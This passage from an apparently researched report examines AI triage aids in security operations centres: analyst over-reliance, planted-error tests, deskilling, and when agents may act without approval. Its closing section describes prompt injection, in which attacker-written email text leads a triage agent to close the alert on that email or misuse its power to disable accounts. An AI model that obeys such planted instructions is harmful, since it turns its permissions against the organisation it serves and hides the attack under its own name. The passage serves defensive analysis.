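Pooling results from several analysts narrows the interval. If ten analysts together catch 60 of 200 errors, the interval is about 24 to 37 per cent, assuming that every decision is independent. The true interval is wider because decisions by the same analyst resemble one another. If the correlation between those decisions is 0.1, the 200 decisions carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval is about 20 to 42 per cent. That is still narrow enough to show that a team's analysts miss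 more than half of the aid's errors.

Tests take a long time mainly because they need many errors. At a realistic error rate of 5 per cent, one analyst would have to review 400 alerts to see 20 errors, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes per alert. A higher error rate would shorten the test but make analysts suspicious. A SOC could instead plant two errors a month in the normal work of each of its ten analysts, which would produce 60 errors in three months. If the analysts caught 18, the estimated catch rate would be 30 per cent, with an interval from 19 to 43 per cent. To find out whether a remedy has raised the catch rate from 30 to 50 per cent, the team would need about 90 errors before the change and 90 after it, and somewhat more if analysts differ a lot.

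An analyst can also wrongly accept details other than the verdict. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that LLM output can be partly correct, which complicates the usual measures of over-reliance. An analyst may reject a draft's verdict but leave an invented address in the ticket, where the next person will block it. The team should therefore plant false details in some drafted tickets with correct verdicts and count those cases separately.

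### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

Asking analysts to decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the best-supported ways to limit over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews earlier research in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance. The evidence comes from other fields. For example, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that paired cognitive forcing with wrong advice on nutrition. In a SOC, an analyst who has to investigate first saves no time. If a manual investigation takes 15 minutes, comparing the answers takes one more, and checking an AI draft takes 5, then deciding first on every alert raises the time per alert from 5 minutes to 16. Doing it on a random tenth of alerts raises the average to about 6.

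People can also become attached to their first answer. In the experiment by Tariq and colleagues, participants who started out wrong and then received correct advice ignored it in 14 of 42 cases. Deciding before seeing the advice makes most sense where a missed attack would be very harmful and someone else will review any disagreement.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Liu and Gao cite one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it, but only when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that restates the verdict in fluent prose gives the analyst nothing to check. Screenshots like those the university SOC's companion attached to its drafts are at least meant to make checking easier.

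Expertise may not protect people from persuasive AI explanations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and online crowdworkers judged tutoring decisions with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people made more mistakes with its label than with no AI, whether or not the label came with an explanation. The tutors were generally misled less than the crowdworkers, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its reasoning in text without highlighting the relevant passages. A SOC that relies on its senior analysts to recognize bad explanations should test whether they do.

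Showing uncertainty helps only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 alerts and marks 200 alerts as "unsure". If 80 of the mistakes are among those 200, an analyst who checks only the unsure alerts can find most of the mistakes in a fifth of the time it would take to check them all. If the AI marks alerts at random, the analyst will find only about 20 mistakes, and the lack of an "unsure" mark will discourage checking the other 80. A team can use past alerts to test whether the AI is more often wrong when it is unsure, without involving an analyst.

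An average accuracy figure is even weaker. Bono's analysts knew the agent's error rates but still accepted 46 per cent of its false "harmless" verdicts, because an average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Cautious language has a drawback too, since Tariq and colleagues saw people ignore right answers that the model had hedged. The analyst's own confidence is also a poor substitute for evidence. In simulations of ContextBuddy, Singh and colleagues tried a rule by which the analyst accepted a suggestion only if it made their prediction more confident. An analyst who follows that rule will reject a suggestion that lowers their confidence, even if it leads to the right answer.

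Training on typical failures is promising but almost untested in SOCs. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reviews an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which all participants judged simulated alerts, 32 per cent of which were attacks. Those who had trained on alerts that were 52 per cent attacks caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than those who had trained on 12 per cent. Beginners may need to see many attacks before they can recognise one, and the ordinary alert queue contains too few.

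Analysts also seem to learn more from seeing an aid's errors than from being warned about them. Lit and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but much less once they had seen how accurate it actually was. In a SOC, a trainer could show analysts the aid's last twenty mistakes and ask what they had in common. If most of them followed an empty log search, the lesson would be to rerun the search whenever a draft reports no results, which takes a minute and leaves the analyst free to trust the aid elsewhere. A general warning to be careful would probably lead analysts to reject more right verdicts along with wrong ones.

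Adding simulated attacks to the queue might offset the effect of real attacks being rare, but many would be needed. To raise the share of attacks among the example's 509 flagged alerts from 1.9 to 5 per cent, a SOC would have to add about 17 a day, which would take nearly three hours of analysts' time. Raising the share among the closed alerts to even 1 per cent would require about 95 a day. Practice on simulated attacks is also unproven as a way to help analysts spot real ones that look different.

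Of the remedies, accountability has the least evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that affect automation bias but gives no figure for SOC work. Analysts who fear blame for a missed attack may escalate everything. One participant in the false alarm experiment admitted to escalating many more alerts than seemed justified "so that a threat would not go unnoticed."

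The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that analysts will correct fewer errors if agreeing with the AI takes one click and disagreeing takes a paragraph. Many SOCs would still think it prudent to require a written reason from any analyst who overrules the AI. It would be better to ask analysts for the deciding fact whether they agree or disagree, perhaps on a random sample of tickets. At 30 seconds a ticket, a nine-person team handling 432 tickets a day would spend 3.6 hours a day in total if it did this for every ticket, or about 20 minutes for one in ten.

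### When the AI trusts its tools too much

An AI aid can over-rely on its own tools, such as reputation services and log searches, much as an analyst can over-rely on the aid. Liu and Gao measured this in October 2026 with LLMs that check code for security flaws. They used 916 C or C++ functions, each in a flawed and a repaired version. A separate program analysed the code and gave the LLM notes on it. Some notes were true, and others were false reassurances that a missing safety check was present or false warnings that an existing check was missing. The LLM also had the code, so it could have verified any note. The researchers collected 16,572 verdicts across eleven model configurations from four vendors.

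False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. A model told that a check was missing looked for it and found it, but seldom looked when told that the check was there. In a replication on seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false warnings did (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 24), and true notes barely helped.

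Bono's analysts may have behaved the same way, since false "harmless" verdicts seemed to mislead them more than false "malicious" ones. Readers can check a warning by looking for the threat, but they have a reason to stop looking once they are reassured. The comparison is only suggestive, because judging isolated functions is a very different task from reading emails.

The best instruction to be sceptical raised the models' accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new code. A separate verification step worked better. The model checked each note against the code in a separate call, then received a list of the notes that failed before it gave a verdict. On 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The step also needs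 an extra call for every note, which makes it slower and more expensive.

An empty search result may be the most common false assurance in triage. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, each of the common agent designs got at least one empty result in between 97 and 208 of its 225 attack investigations. AIDA got empty results in only ten investigations, but it wrongly dismissed four of those attacks, compared with three of the other 215. The 31 verdicts that its internal debate reversed were all false alarms, so the debate saved analysts some work but did not catch any missed attacks.

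These errors can pass through to the analyst. If a reputation service wrongly lists an intruder's address as clean and the agent accepts it, the analyst receives a false "benign" verdict with a genuine record attached. Opening the record would only reinforce the mistake. To catch it, either the analyst or the agent would need a second source, such as the sign-in log. A team can test the agent for this far more easily than it can test people, by replaying old attacks with one false "clean" result planted in each and counting how many the agent still escalates. Because the agent won't grow tired or suspicious, the team can run several hundred cases overnight and get a narrow confidence interval for the escalation rate.

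## Keeping analysts' skills

A team can find out overnight whether an agent still escalates old attacks, but it takes much longer to learn whether the analysts who supervise the agent could still judge those attacks themselves. Analysts' skills can fade, or fail to develop, over months in which every ticket looks fine.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, is about industrial plants. It explains that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't automate, and also have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. They still have to handle the hard cases, but no longer get to practise on the easy ones.

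Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Such knowledge also develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Operators take over when something unusual is happening, and at those times they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

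Operators who only monitor a process also know less about its current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. An analyst who inherits an incident after an agent has run forty searches would have the same problem. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, may require the most spending on training.

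Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by other people's studies. Some of it concerns physical skills, such as timing a control movement, that have no equivalent in triage, but its points about knowledge and feedback apply better. Bainbridge noted an exception for operators who face frequent alarms, since they get plenty of practice during normal work. SOC analysts got this practice until AI began to handle the alarms.

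### How good a training ground is triage?

First-tier triage is relatively easy to automate because it is repetitive and often follows a playbook, but it is also where many analysts learn the job. Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, describes juniors working through the same phishing lure dozens of times until they know what normal looks like. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, a 2026 report from an industry consortium, likewise says that AI first automates the layer of work where analysts have learned judgment.

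But triage may not be very good training. In Bainbridge's theory, people need feedback to develop skills, and analysts seldom find out whether an alert they closed was an attack. The analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested without AI could not explain most of their correct verdicts. The two doctoral students who worked tier 1 shifts at the university SOC spent most of their time copying details between tools, which probably taught them little after the first week.

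Automation can even show a trainee more attacks. In the example SOC with ten attacks among 10,000 daily alerts, an analyst who judges 48 randomly chosen alerts a day sees an attack about once every 21 working days. If an aid closes most of the harmless alerts and the analyst judges 48 of those it flags, the analyst sees almost one attack a day. In the experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who trained on a higher share of attacks later caught more of them. However, a trainee who sees only flagged alerts learns less about ordinary activity. And if every alert arrives with a verdict and a finished report, the trainee gets little practice in finding attacks.

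### Three kinds of loss

Deskilling can affect both experienced analysts and novices. A SOC may also hire fewer novices, which reduces the supply of future experts even if every current analyst is excellent.

These problems need different evidence. Testing experienced analysts before and after they start using AI can reveal a loss of skill. Novices would probably improve over six months even if AI had slowed their learning, so researchers have to compare them with novices who learned without it. Hiring and promotion records are the best evidence on entry-level jobs.

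The remedies also differ, because regular practice without AI may maintain a senior analyst's skills but does not help a graduate who cannot get a job.

### What SOC staff say, and what Gartner predicts

In August and September 2026, Swimlane, which sells AI agents for security work, surveyed 500 security workers and leaders in the US and UK whose organisations already used AI. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 62 per cent said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24 per cent said it was limiting them. The two groups were about equally likely to say that AI had made their jobs more satisfying (92 and 91 per cent).

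Respondents were less optimistic about newcomers. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports that 47 per cent expected the path into the profession to become harder. That figure includes 37 per cent who expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10 per cent who expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Another 41 per cent expected new specialist roles in overseeing AI, and only 1 per cent thought the career path would stay largely the same.

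This is a vendor's opinion survey. It did not measure anyone's skill, and people can easily misjudge their own abilities. Of those surveyed, 92 per cent were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but the analysts in Bono's phishing trial caught only about half of the agent's planted errors. The survey also left out anyone who had tried and failed to get a first job in a SOC.

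The most useful finding from Swimlane's survey is that people's satisfaction is almost no guide to whether they are learning. Bainbridge expected operators to resent being reduced to monitors, and knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. Swimlane's respondents seem to have felt no such resentment, so a manager who waits for complaints may never find out that analysts are losing their skills.

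Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that foundational security analysis skills will erode in 75 per cent of SOC teams by 2030, according to The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*. A SOC that has never tested its analysts without AI could not tell whether their skills had eroded.

### Experienced doctors before and after AI

None of the Microsoft, Google and Cloud Security Alliance trials measured how well the same analysts worked without AI before and after months of using it, and possibly no published study of SOC analysts has. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

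*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomise patients, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and other changes over the six months could also have contributed.

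A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
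| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences such as patients' age, neither group's results without AI had changed significantly. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear sign that it had improved or weakened their own skills.

The trial does not rule out deskilling, though. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points or a rise of about two. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed, too few to show much about each of them.

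Neither study gives a figure a SOC could use. Spotting a polyp in a moving image is a visual skill, while triage depends more on knowing where to look and what the records mean. The doctors also still did the whole examination themselves. An analyst whose agent runs every search loses much more practice, so the decline could be larger. But an analyst can usually pause to look up a forgotten command. The two studies suggest that skills may decline within months, but not that they always do.

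### Learning to program with an assistant

The clearest evidence about learning comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model but one that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

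The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test (p = 0.010), which is about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives 17 per cent. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. An analyst who checks an AI's draft needs a similar ability to notice that something is wrong and work out why.

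Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Mean time | Mean quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
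| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as those without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. However, participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested or better at programming.

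The trial's results apply only partly to a SOC. More than nine in ten participants had at least four years' coding experience, so they were more like analysts learning a new SIEM than graduates in their first job. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure what they would have known after a year of regular work. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to cause a greater loss than chat assistants, because people can use agents without having to think about what to ask.

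SOCs are already moving in that direction. The eSentire analysts mostly asked GPT-4 to explain commands or improve their writing, and the explanations could have taught them something. At the university SOC, analysts filed the Companion's draft essentially word for word on about a third of tickets. Those analysts were experienced, but a trainee who did the same would be working more like the programmers who handed over their coding.

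### When AI teaches

Experiments in other fields show that AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those with earlier access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The same review cites trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

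The results may differ because people asked the AI for different things. In the first trial, the gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In the trials that found harm, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. People again chose how to use the AI, so these patterns suggest but do not prove that explanations cause learning.

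The Cisco report cites an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing with AI put in less effort and still did better without it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to settle anything, but the result is a reason not to assume that novices should always start without AI.

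A good AI tutor could be very useful to a new analyst. It can explain an unfamiliar command when senior colleagues are off shift and answer basic questions as often as needed. It may also change what people ask their colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 participants no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which syntax to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and design. Most of them also thought learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error.

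A similar change in a SOC could free senior analysts to teach local facts that the AI doesn't know, such as how often students set up tunnels. But these facts often come up in conversations about something else, and a trainee who asks fewer questions will have fewer of those conversations.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

Job postings provide some evidence, though not about SOCs alone. The Cisco report compares cybersecurity postings on the job site Indeed across the G7 economies from October 2025 to March 2026 with those from the same months a year earlier. Postings grew by 9.5 per cent overall, by 65 per cent for jobs with a senior title, and by 5.9 per cent for jobs with a junior title.

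Only 0.7 per cent of the postings had a junior title and 6.7 per cent had a senior one. The other 92.6 per cent had neither and may include many entry-level jobs, some called simply "SOC analyst". The figures also can't show that AI caused the difference. D3 Security's *The SOC Rebuild Index* (2026), a vendor's analysis of US security postings in August 2026, found no mention of AI in 67 per cent of them, but employers can cut junior jobs because of AI without mentioning it in their remaining advertisements.

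A shortage of senior analysts could develop even if every SOC does what is sensible for itself. Suppose a SOC loses one senior analyst a year, training a replacement takes three years, and half of all trainees leave before they finish. The SOC then has to hire two trainees a year. It could save their salaries by letting AI do their work and recruiting senior analysts from other SOCs, but that works only while other SOCs keep training people.

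In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, Gartner analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard forecast that a third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year by 2028, partly because juniors will get less of the experience they need for promotion. The forecast could prove wrong if AI also reduces the number of senior analysts that SOCs need.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

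Some skills are not worth the effort of maintaining. Few SOCs would suffer if analysts forgot how to format a ticket or copy an address from one tool to another. Remembering a query language's exact syntax may soon matter little too, as long as analysts can tell whether a query searched the right logs for the right period.

A team can judge whether a skill is worth keeping by imagining that the AI is unavailable, that it is wrong, or that the attack is new. Reading a raw sign-in log, thinking of a second explanation for the same evidence, and knowing which machines normally connect to each other would matter in all three cases. If the only worry is that the AI might be unavailable, a second model from another vendor may be a cheaper backup than human practice. But it would be less useful if both models had the same weakness or relied on the same outdated asset database.

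The best argument for full automation here is that practice would be wasted if AI became so reliable that analysts never improved on it. But Bainbridge's reply still has some force, because people who supervise an AI that fails once in five years have five years to forget what to do. The value of practice depends on how much damage a failure would do and how much practised analysts could reduce it.

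### Ways to stay in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. An analyst could work the first half hour without the aid, which would also give them a sense of what is happening on the network. If an alert takes 15 minutes by hand and checking the aid's draft takes five, the analyst spends 30 minutes on two alerts that would have taken ten with the aid. The practice adds 20 minutes of work a day, about 4 per cent of an eight-hour shift. The aid should still process those alerts in the background and show its results afterwards, so that the SOC has a second chance to catch an attack and the analyst gets feedback. If the analyst and the aid disagree, a senior colleague should settle the case, because the aid may be wrong.

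For ten analysts who work 220 days a year at $60 an hour, this would cost about $44,000 a year. If practice raised their chance of stopping a $5 million breach from 30 to 50 per cent when the AI has failed, it would save $1 million per failure on average. The practice would then pay for itself if the AI failed in this way about once in 23 years. The 20-point improvement is an assumption, as nobody seems to have measured the effect of such practice in a SOC.

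Drills on past incidents can cover attacks that a half-hour session will almost never include. The trainer hands out the original alerts and logs in stages, and the analyst decides at each stage what to check and whether to act. The NCSA break-in would make a good drill because the attacker downloaded files within two minutes, long before the full extent of the attack was clear. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. A trainer could therefore change one fact each time the drill is run, such as by making the asset database out of date.

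AI can write such drills with little effort, but Gartner's Pete Shoard warned Cybersecurity Dive that staff might then depend too much on AI to tell them about new threats. If the same model writes the drills and aids the analysts, the drills may also leave out attacks it fails to recognise. Real incidents and the red team are safer sources of drills.

The Cisco report recommends that junior staff do foundational tasks by hand in dedicated rotations and also act as the primary auditors of AI-generated work. The rotations are sensible, especially if a trainee spends a few weeks on each type of alert and a senior analyst reviews the results. Making juniors the main auditors is riskier because they have the least knowledge to spot mistakes, and Bainbridge doubted whether an unskilled person could monitor automation at all. Juniors can learn from auditing, but someone more experienced should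 audit the same cases.

Analysts can explain a verdict before they close the ticket by naming the fact that settled it and one fact that would have changed their mind. The second fact is harder to copy from the AI's draft. Bainbridge observed that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and analysts could fill in a compulsory text box just as inattentively. Explaining two or three cases a week aloud to a colleague would probably teach them more than typing a sentence on every ticket. For trainees, the AI could hold back its verdict and offer hints, such as which log to check next.

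None of these practices has good evidence from SOCs, and all of them take time. In a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 60 per cent of respondents named lack of time due to workload as their greatest barrier to training. An AI aid that saves time can remove that barrier, but only if managers set aside some of the saved hours for practice before analysts use them all to handle more alerts.

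### A quarterly test without AI

A SOC needs to test its analysts without the aid to find out whether their skills are declining. These tests complement planted-error tests, which show whether analysts catch the aid's mistakes but not whether they can investigate alone.

The team should measure a baseline before it introduces the aid, because nobody can recreate one later. A SOC that already uses AI can still take a baseline, but it will detect only later changes. Suppose a SOC has ten analysts and a pool of 120 past alerts whose correct verdicts are known. About half should be attacks. Each analyst judges 40 alerts for the baseline and 20 more in each of the next four quarters, drawn at random from those they have not yet judged. Random selection makes it less likely that an unusually hard set will look like a loss of skill. Analysts can use the SIEM, the asset database and documentation,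 but no AI. The team records the verdict, the time taken, and whether the analyst named the fact that settled the case.

At 15 minutes an alert, each quarterly test takes an analyst five hours, which they can spread over several weeks. Testing the whole team costs about $3,000 a quarter in working time and produces 200 decisions, compared with 400 in the baseline. If analysts start with 80 per cent of verdicts right, one quarter's test has a good chance of detecting a fall of about ten percentage points, and a full year of tests could detect a fall of about seven. Both figures assume independent decisions, so the smallest falls the tests can reliably detect are somewhat larger. A fall of six points, like the one in the Polish study, could easily go unnoticed.

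This test, like a planted-error test, is much too small to rank individual analysts. They may be more willing to take part if their scores aren't used in their appraisals.

A steady test score does not prove that the aid is harmless, because analysts may get better at the tests through practice while their other skills decline. A SOC can check this by giving half of its analysts the aid three to six months before the others and comparing the two halves. Five people in each half would reveal only a large difference, but several SOCs could run the same comparison and pool their results. That would provide the before-and-after evidence that the field seems to lack.

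New analysts need a separate comparison. A large SOC could randomly assign half its trainees to an aid that gives hints and the other half to one that drafts the whole ticket, then test both groups without AI after six months. A smaller SOC could test each new analyst at six months and compare the results with those of recruits who took the same test before the SOC introduced the aid, though it would need several years of recruits to learn much.

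If scores fall, the team can use the records of the deciding fact to find which skills have weakened. For example, analysts may still interpret sign-in logs correctly but no longer think to check the asset database. The team could then have analysts practice that step, or have the aid display the database entry beside every alert and accept that analysts will no longer look it up. The second option is reasonable only if someone else keeps the database accurate.

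## Deciding when the AI may act without approval

Speed is the strongest argument for full automation. Analysts can't stop an attack that ends before they open the alert, so the argument would hold even if they judged every alert better than the AI.

### The case for full automation

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes among its customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. Both companies' comparisons with the previous year imply an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest data theft ReliaQuest recorded took six minutes, down from almost four and a half hours in 2024,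 and Cybersecurity Dive describes one in CrowdStrike's data that took no more than four minutes.

If an alert waits 20 minutes in a queue and an analyst needs ten more to judge it, the average intruder has already reached a second machine. More analysts would shorten the wait, but the fastest intruder took 27 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read an alert and approve a response. Both companies sell defences against fast attackers, and a record is weak evidence of how fast a typical attack moves. Still, their averages nearly agree even though they come from different customers.

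Many SOCs also can't review every alert they receive. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which organisations never investigated 55 per cent of their alerts, and only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigated every one. SOCs presumably skip the alerts that look least dangerous, and so miss less than 55 per cent of attacks. But nobody reviews the skipped alerts now, so an AI that reads them is an improvement if it catches some of the attacks among them.

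Finally, evidence against full automation may be out of date if it comes from older models, because current models are much better than those in most of the human trials. In 2026, AI-assisted researchers showed how to exploit a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP's own developers had suspected the problem for two years but had not found a way to exploit it.

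Governments take the argument from speed seriously. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced plans in July 2026 for Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents, because attackers could "move at machine speed". Computer Weekly describes agents that would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person to intervene. The system is still only a plan. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* says its requirements include AI reliable enough to be used confidently in production and agents that remain under each organisation's control.

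### The rush to patch PHP

The PHP episode of October 2026 is a good test of the argument from speed. Under the right conditions, two flaws in PHP let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer found the first signs of one of them in 2024. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly, partly because every option risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after those reports and one day after word of the flaws leaked.

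*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Attackers found them soon afterwards. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches appeared.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. An AI with an accurate list of the organisation's software could have answered the first question in seconds and blocked suspicious requests in the meantime. Without that list, it would have had to search for PHP too. The episode supports letting the AI gather facts and apply temporary blocks without approval. It less strongly supports letting the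 AI install patches or shut down servers without approval, since PHP's own experts had spent months worrying about what a fix might break.

People in a hurry may not have chosen well either. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation, which could mean the precautions were unnecessary or that they worked.

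### Where machines already act alone

SOCs have long let machines act alone on some threats. Antivirus programs quarantine known malware, mail filters discard spam, and the supercomputing centre's router has blocked addresses automatically since 2020. In each case the machine looks for something specific, and someone can usually reverse a mistake within minutes.

AI agents are spreading quickly, though often in roles where they don't take action. Kelly reports that in Dropzone's survey, 39 per cent of respondents had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39 per cent used it for autonomous investigations, which can still end with a report for a person to judge. Dropzone sells an AI agent for such investigations, so its respondents may be keener on these agents than most SOCs are.

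In Help Net Security's *Bringing AI into the SOC means watching for shadow AI* (2026), Vince Stoffer of Corelight, a network security company, says a person is still needed before agents block anything or respond to an attack. William MacMillian, in SC Media's *A Framework for Human-AI Partnership in the SOC*, compares end-to-end automation to a pilot programming the autopilot to fly an entire combat mission, but he rules out only automated repairs that exceed an organisation's risk tolerance.

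### What a hasty mistake costs

A defender whose tool crashes a server causes the kind of disruption they are meant to prevent, while an attacker may lose nothing from the same crash. Dave Chismon warns in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

Acting at once pays only if the evidence is strong enough. Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack, H the extra harm from waiting for a person, and S the cost of acting on a harmless alert. Acting at once is cheaper when

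pH > (1 − p)S, or equivalently p > S/(S + H).

In the earlier ransomware example, waiting added $5,000 of damage and a needless disconnection cost $200, so the AI should disconnect the laptop whenever p is above about 3.8 per cent. The average flag in the 10,000-alert SOC falls below even this low threshold, because only 1.9 per cent of flagged alerts come from attacks. If those costs applied to every flag and the AI disconnected a machine each time, it would prevent about $47,500 of damage a day but lose about $100,000 to needless disconnections, so it should act only on flags with stronger evidence. If shutting down a payroll server cost $100,000 and waiting added $50,000 of damage, p would need to be at least 67 per cent.

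These calculations work only if the AI's estimates of p are accurate. A team can check the estimates against past alerts. Of the alerts the AI rated 70 per cent likely to be attacks, about 70 per cent should have been attacks. An estimate can still be badly wrong if the AI lacks a local fact, such as an unrecorded backup. An AI agent could sometimes get this information by asking the account's owner, as long as it doesn't contact them through the account that may be stolen.

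Machines can also repeat a mistake very quickly. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An AI agent with permission to disconnect any computer could do similar damage within one company. The NCSC warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A SOC can limit the damage by allowing an agent, say, five disconnections an hour before it has to ask for approval. Someone on call must be able to raise that limit, or it will hold the agent back during a real outbreak.

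### Text that attackers control

A triage agent reads a lot of text that attackers may have written, including emails, filenames and web requests. This text may contain instructions aimed at the agent, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In a SOC, hidden instructions might lead an agent to close the alert about the email that contains them. If the agent can also disable accounts, an attacker might try to use that power against the organisation.

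The agencies call this kind of misuse a "confused deputy", because the attacker gets a trusted agent to do what the attacker has no permission to do. The logs then show the action under the agent's name, which can delay detection.

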